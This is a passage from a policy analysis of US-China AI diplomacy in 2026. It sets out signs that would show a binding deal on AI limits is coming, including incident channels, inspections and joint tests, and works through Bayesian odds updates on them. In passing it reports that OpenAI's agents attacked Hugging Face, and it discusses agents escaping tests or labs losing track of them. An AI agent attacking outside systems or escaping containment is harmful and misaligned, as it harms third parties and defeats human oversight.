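The bargaining model depends on what each side believes about its own chances, so Beijing's expectations matter more than the actual gap. Outsiders can't observe what Xi and his advisers think, but they can ask what Beijing would do if it expected to catch up and whether it would act differently if it had given up.

Official statements are the weakest evidence of whether Beijing accepts the US lead. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record. A government can easily choose the most flattering measure, and it might choose the same one if it were worried. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call export controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who would like Washington to drop the controls.

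Executives at leading Chinese laboratories are gloomier. Anthropic reports that they fear falling further behind for lack of compute. The shortage probably does hurt them, but they also have a reason to stress it, since doing so may win them subsidies or permission to import chips. Their actions are better evidence. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has delayed releases. Admissions of trouble to shareholders are also worth following, because a listed company usually prefers to sound confident. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI notes that its market value rose about tenfold by July. Investors were clearly optimistic about the company, but that is weak evidence of how the government views the race.

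Investment suggests that China's largest technology companies haven't given up on catching up. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that they will spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with $764 billion for their American counterparts. Some analyses put their spending growth above 80%, slightly faster than the American rate. But a company that expected to stay behind might still spend heavily to serve Chinese customers. A clearer sign would be state funding for very large training runs, which make little sense unless the goal is to reach the frontier.

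Government plans suggest Beijing may define winning differently from Washington. Anthropic describes a national programme, the AI+ Initiative, which gives high priority to spreading AI through the economy and the state. Anthropic also mentions China's focus on "embodied intelligence", such as robots. If Chinese leaders think the country that uses AI best will win, even an 18-month gap between models might not persuade them they have lost. This would be a serious problem for McGuire's plan, because export controls might slow Chinese laboratories without changing the belief he wants to change.

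China's reluctance to buy H200s is more informative because it means giving up computing power. The H200 outperforms Huawei's best chip, and Chinese companies need all the computing power they can get. A government that expected the contest to end within two years would probably take every chip it could buy. Turning them down is consistent with believing that the contest will be long and that China will do better with its own supply.

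Even this evidence should shift an analyst's view only a little, because low orders have several possible explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst begins 70% confident that Beijing expects to catch up. Low orders might be 80% likely if Beijing expects this and 50% likely if it doesn't, since smuggled and rented chips could explain them in either case. Seeing low orders should then raise the analyst's confidence only to 79%.

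Beijing's requests in negotiations could be more revealing. So far it has wanted looser export controls and access to high-bandwidth memory, which would help it compete. A government that had stopped expecting to catch up would have more reason to ask for limits on American models and to accept limits of its own in return. If such an offer were 5% likely from a government that expected to catch up and 40% likely from one that didn't, it would cut the analyst's confidence that Beijing expected to catch up from 70% to 23%. The analyst would still have to rule out that Beijing made the offer because it feared an American accident, since it might do so while still expecting to win.

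## Signs that both governments share the fear and will be bound

A government that expects to win the race might still accept limits if it feared an accident badly enough. American and Chinese leaders often mention the dangers of AI, but they don't always mean the same danger, and talking about it commits them to little. Their actions are better evidence, especially actions a government would avoid if it didn't intend to sign a binding deal.

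### What each government says it fears

Scott Bessent has described the danger of AI sometimes as misuse and sometimes as losing to China. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, he wanted to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 23 June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). The fear of losing in these last two statements is a reason to race harder.

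His speech of 10 November came closer to addressing loss of control. He wanted the two countries to guard against shared risks, keep "human judgment firmly in command" and alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. A runaway agent would be an obvious example, though The Straits Times' account of the speech doesn't mention one. Ten days later he returned to misuse. Frudd reports that he told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from dangerous Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

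Trump has mostly denied that AI could escape human control. In September he phoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him over speakerphone, "The robots will not be taking over." He called the idea a hoax, according to Financial Express. In the CBS interview broadcast on 8 November he said, "I don't mind guardrails." But he called the risks manageable, and The Indian Express found it unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

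After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said it would be good to have safeguards on at least a minimal basis, a remark that may be the source of news reports of "minimum guardrails". Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*. Vladimir Putin, who joined the two leaders that day, said all three broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI, which he didn't name, to prevent security threats.

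Xi's statements come closest to expressing a fear of losing control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he called for keeping AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

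Even this phrase is ambiguous, since it could mean that engineers must be able to shut a system down, that an officer must approve a strike, or that the state must control the companies. Xi also spoke of preventing AI "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase could cover a faulty system, a hacker or a leak of secrets.

The Chinese foreign ministry's reply to Dario Amodei on 14 September doesn't settle whether Beijing would accept a mutual slowdown without restrictions on chip sales to China. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego. He was answering a question about an essay that called for both pacing AI development and keeping the chip restrictions, and his complaint fits the restrictions better.

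Other prominent people in China have been more explicit. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". aisafetychina, which collected these remarks, cautions that the views of Chinese experts help shape the debate but don't represent official policy.

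In the statements above, no leader names his own country's laboratories as the likely source of a disaster. A president who did would give his public a reason to accept limits at home, and that would be better evidence of a shared fear than another call for human control.

### Why actions count for more than words

A government that would never accept limits can still praise human control. As Fearon's model shows, a statement reveals little if a bluffing state would say it too. For example, Trump said on 8 November that he didn't mind guardrails, said on the 19th that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and announced "joint guardrails" on the 20th. An analyst who took each remark at face value would have changed their forecast three times in under two weeks.

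Denials are weak evidence too. On 24 September Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails at that day's summit (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026), but the two governments were discussing them anyway (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

Two governments can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Both claimed stability, but Washington presented it as practical deals and Beijing as a doctrine. A sentence about AI is therefore more informative if both governments publish it and define its terms the same way.

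Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre is a stronger sign than making a statement, because a government can't take back the secrets they see, even if no deal follows. A government that only wanted to look cooperative would have good reason to refuse.

But a government can take an action that hurts its own country for reasons unrelated to a deal. When Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos in June, it hurt an American company to protect American security, and it got no Chinese restraint in return. Before treating such an action as a sign of a deal, an analyst should ask whether the government would have taken it anyway.

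### Nine signs, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the signs by how reluctant a government would be to give each one if it did not intend to accept limits. The readings are for late November 2026. The order is a judgement, and some neighbouring signs could change places.

| Sign | Present reading | Where to look | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Words about a shared danger | Frequent, but vague about whose systems are dangerous | Both governments' texts, in both languages | The two sides use one phrase for different dangers |
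| 2. Technical experts in the delegations | Economic officials lead the talks | Delegation lists over several rounds | Experts give one presentation and don't return |
| 3. Domestic duties to report incidents | A bill in the United States, and a call for a wider risk system in China | Congress, and rules from Chinese ministries | The duty covers attacks on companies but not failures of their own models |
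| 4. An agreed threshold for notifying the other side | None published | A joint text, or matching instructions to companies | A threshold so high that no incident in 2026 would have met it |
| 5. Use of the channel in a real incident | No publicly known case | Statements from both capitals and from the victim | A test message, or a warning sent after the press has the story |
| 6. Joint tests of AI models | Plans to exchange methods | CAISI and Chinese testing bodies | Tests of old or freely available models |
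| 7. Funding for verification | No joint programme announced | Budgets and research grants | Money for enforcing export controls |
| 8. Accepting inspection | No public offer | Invitations to data centres, and laws that let inspectors in | A tour of a showcase site |
| 9. Delaying one's own systems in return for the same | No public offer | Matching announcements, then release dates and power use | A delay that comes from a shortage of chips |

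For now, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI belongs in the first row, as words alone. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding would be better evidence if both armed forces issued orders naming the decisions a human must make.

Bessent set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men handle economic relations between the two countries and are senior enough to make promises, but they would need specialists to tell them whether an AI agent had escaped from a test.

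Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) explains that political will can come to nothing if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Leaders' support then produces "a channel rather than a process". The turnover of senior American officials every four years makes this worse. It would therefore be more encouraging to see the same named specialists at several rounds than a large delegation at one. Washington sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, by McGuire's account, but the talks still stalled.

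Domestic reporting duties are stronger evidence because they bind companies. The FRONTIER Act would create such a duty in the United States. The Associated Press reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks", which could mean a reporting duty or something else. A government might also want incident reports only to protect its own hospitals and banks, so passing a reporting law would only modestly raise the chance of a deal.

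An agreed threshold would show more, because each government would accept that it must sometimes tell its rival something embarrassing. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Once a threshold exists, analysts can test it against known cases. If it wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in or the breach of the Australian health portal, it probably requires very little of either side.

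The first real use of the channel will be more informative for some kinds of incident than for others. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could fairly easily warn the other side about criminals, but it would find it much harder to report that one of its own laboratories had lost track of an AI agent, because doing so would mean admitting a failure and revealing what the agent could do. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

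A joint test, particularly of an unpublished model, would be a bigger step than the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. A joint exercise on military accidents might be easier to arrange. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. The two militaries could work on invented cases without revealing their best systems, but because they would reveal less, the exercise would be weaker evidence than a test of a real model.

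Funding for verification ranks higher because a government that rejects limits has little reason to pay for tools to check them. But some of the same tools can enforce export controls, so American money for tracking smuggled chips would fit McGuire's strategy as well as a deal. A joint programme to detect forbidden training runs without revealing other secrets would be a much stronger sign that both sides were considering limits.

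Inspection and a mutual delay would be the strongest signs, but they would come late, because a government that holds back its own system in return for the other doing the same is already carrying out a small binding deal. The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic don't count as a mutual delay, because the companies were dealing with their own safety problems, not holding back in exchange for Chinese restraint. Z.ai's reported delays don't count either if they happened only because it lacked compute.

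### Signs that point the other way

**Talks tied to trade disputes.** The first AI dialogue under Trump took place during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in November 2026 that officials were preparing the next round within the same trade framework. The link to trade gives the AI talks senior attention and might make it easier to exchange concessions across subjects, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too.

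The November chip rule tested this arrangement. The day before Xi greeted Trump in Shenzhen, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to CNN's report on the summit. The leaders met anyway and discussed AI, which is mildly encouraging. It would be discouraging if Beijing made the incident channel conditional on chip licences, or Washington made it conditional on rare earths, because both sides benefit from the channel whatever happens to trade.

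**Cancelled or empty rounds.** A delayed meeting is only weak evidence against a deal. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first talks under Trump were expected in September. They took place that month, later than Bessent had forecast. A cancellation with no new date would be stronger evidence against a deal, especially after the gap of more than two years that followed the Geneva talks.

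Governments can also use regular meetings to avoid decisions. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thinks Xi's aim at the 2026 summits was to drag things out and keep talking. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says Beijing has learned to deliver on its promises step by step, which preserves its leverage if Washington becomes tougher. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) quotes both men. Slow delivery might suit an AI deal carried out in stages, but several rounds of talks without a text would support Kuo's view.

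**A concealed incident.** If a government knew that one of its country's AI systems had caused serious harm abroad and hid it, that would be strong evidence against a binding deal, because the channel exists for such cases. Analysts would first have to establish who knew, since even OpenAI didn't initially recognise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company might also hide an incident from its own government, which would show that reporting duties were too weak but not that the government had acted in bad faith.

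**State programmes to race.** The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is a mild example, because it doesn't necessarily require more capable frontier models. State funding for a training run far larger than any company could afford would be more serious, as would secret development that cut scientists off from outside contact. A programme announced shortly before a negotiation might be a bargaining chip, like Nixon's missile defences. The test is whether the government offers to give it up.

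### How far one sign should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a binding deal by the end of 2028 at 5%. This starting figure is only an illustration. It corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. When a new sign appears, the analyst multiplies those odds by how many times likelier the sign is if a deal is coming than if one isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if a deal is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it isn't)

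A joint programme to fund verification might have a 40% chance of appearing by 2028 if a deal is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Its appearance would therefore multiply the odds of a deal by four, from 1:19 to 4:19, and raise the estimate from 5% to about 17%. A speech about human control might be 96% likely if a deal is coming and 80% likely otherwise, so it would multiply the odds by only 1.2 and raise the estimate from 5% to about 6%.

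| Example | How likely it is if a deal is coming, compared with if it isn't | Estimate afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides accept inspectors | 10 times | 34% |
| A joint programme to fund verification | 4 times | 17% |
| A published notification threshold | 2 times | 10% |
| A speech about human control | 1.2 times | 6% |
| A round cancelled without a new date | Half | 2.6% |
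| A government conceals a serious incident | A quarter | 1.3% |

Analysts could reasonably choose other multipliers, but they should write them down before the event. Otherwise, they may be tempted to treat whatever happened as important.

A sign that fails to appear is also evidence. If there is still no joint verification programme by the end of the period that the 40% and 10% chances cover, the analyst should lower the estimate from 5% to about 3.4%. The fall is smaller than the rise would have been because the programme was unlikely in both cases.

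Readers can easily count the same evidence several times. The Straits Times, Mint, TechRadar and Rediff all reported the Shenzhen understanding, but each relied on Bessent's interview with CNBC. If the understanding is 1.5 times as likely when a deal is coming as when one is not, it raises the estimate to about 7%. Treating the four reports as separate signs would raise it to 21%.

Related actions cause the same problem. Suppose that a joint verification programme and an exchange of inspectors would each be four times as likely if a deal were coming as if it were not. Treating them as independent would raise the estimated chance of a deal from 5% to 46%. But a verification programme might include trial inspections whether or not a deal was coming. Given the programme, the exchange might be only 1.2 times as likely if a deal were coming, and the combined estimate would be about 20%.

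A frightening incident could produce speeches, new laws and expert meetings within a few weeks. Because these would partly be reactions to the same event, the analyst should ask how surprising each one is given the incident and the other reactions. The analyst should also wait to see which of them last after the public loses interest.

### Dates to watch

United Daily News reported that the two governments had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter and had set the next round of AI talks for 27 November 2026. The first things to establish are whether the round took place and then whether both governments published the same account of it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a discussion would be progress for the dialogue but, on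 its own, only weak evidence that a binding deal was coming.

In September the two countries extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, as ABC Color's *China y EEUU abordan por videoconferencia rebajas arancelarias mutuas antes de la APEC* (2026) reports. HeadTopics expects a decision on extending it again to wait until Trump and Xi meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Another extension would keep the AI talks going but wouldn't show that either side wanted limits on AI.

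Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They could restrain some of Trump's trade policies, but they also want stricter controls on technology exports, according to CNN. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told CNN that the Miami summit was the "last chance" before conditions changed. He was advising American clients with requests for Beijing, and his view may be too pessimistic about AI, since a Democratic Congress might also pass laws on incident reporting.

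| Date | Event | Encouraging for a binding deal | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next AI dialogue | A joint text with a notification threshold and named technical staff | No round by 31 December |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 in Miami | Both publish the Shenzhen understanding and define "major" | One side denies or narrows it |
| January 2027 | The new Congress takes office | A law that makes companies report AI incidents | Chip controls that China has no way to lift by accepting limits |
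| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires | AI talks continue even if the truce lapses | Either side suspends them over trade |
| Mid-February 2027 | Overseas data centres that already serve Chinese customers need licences under the November chip rule | Washington offers licences in return for verified limits | China retaliates by closing the incident channel |
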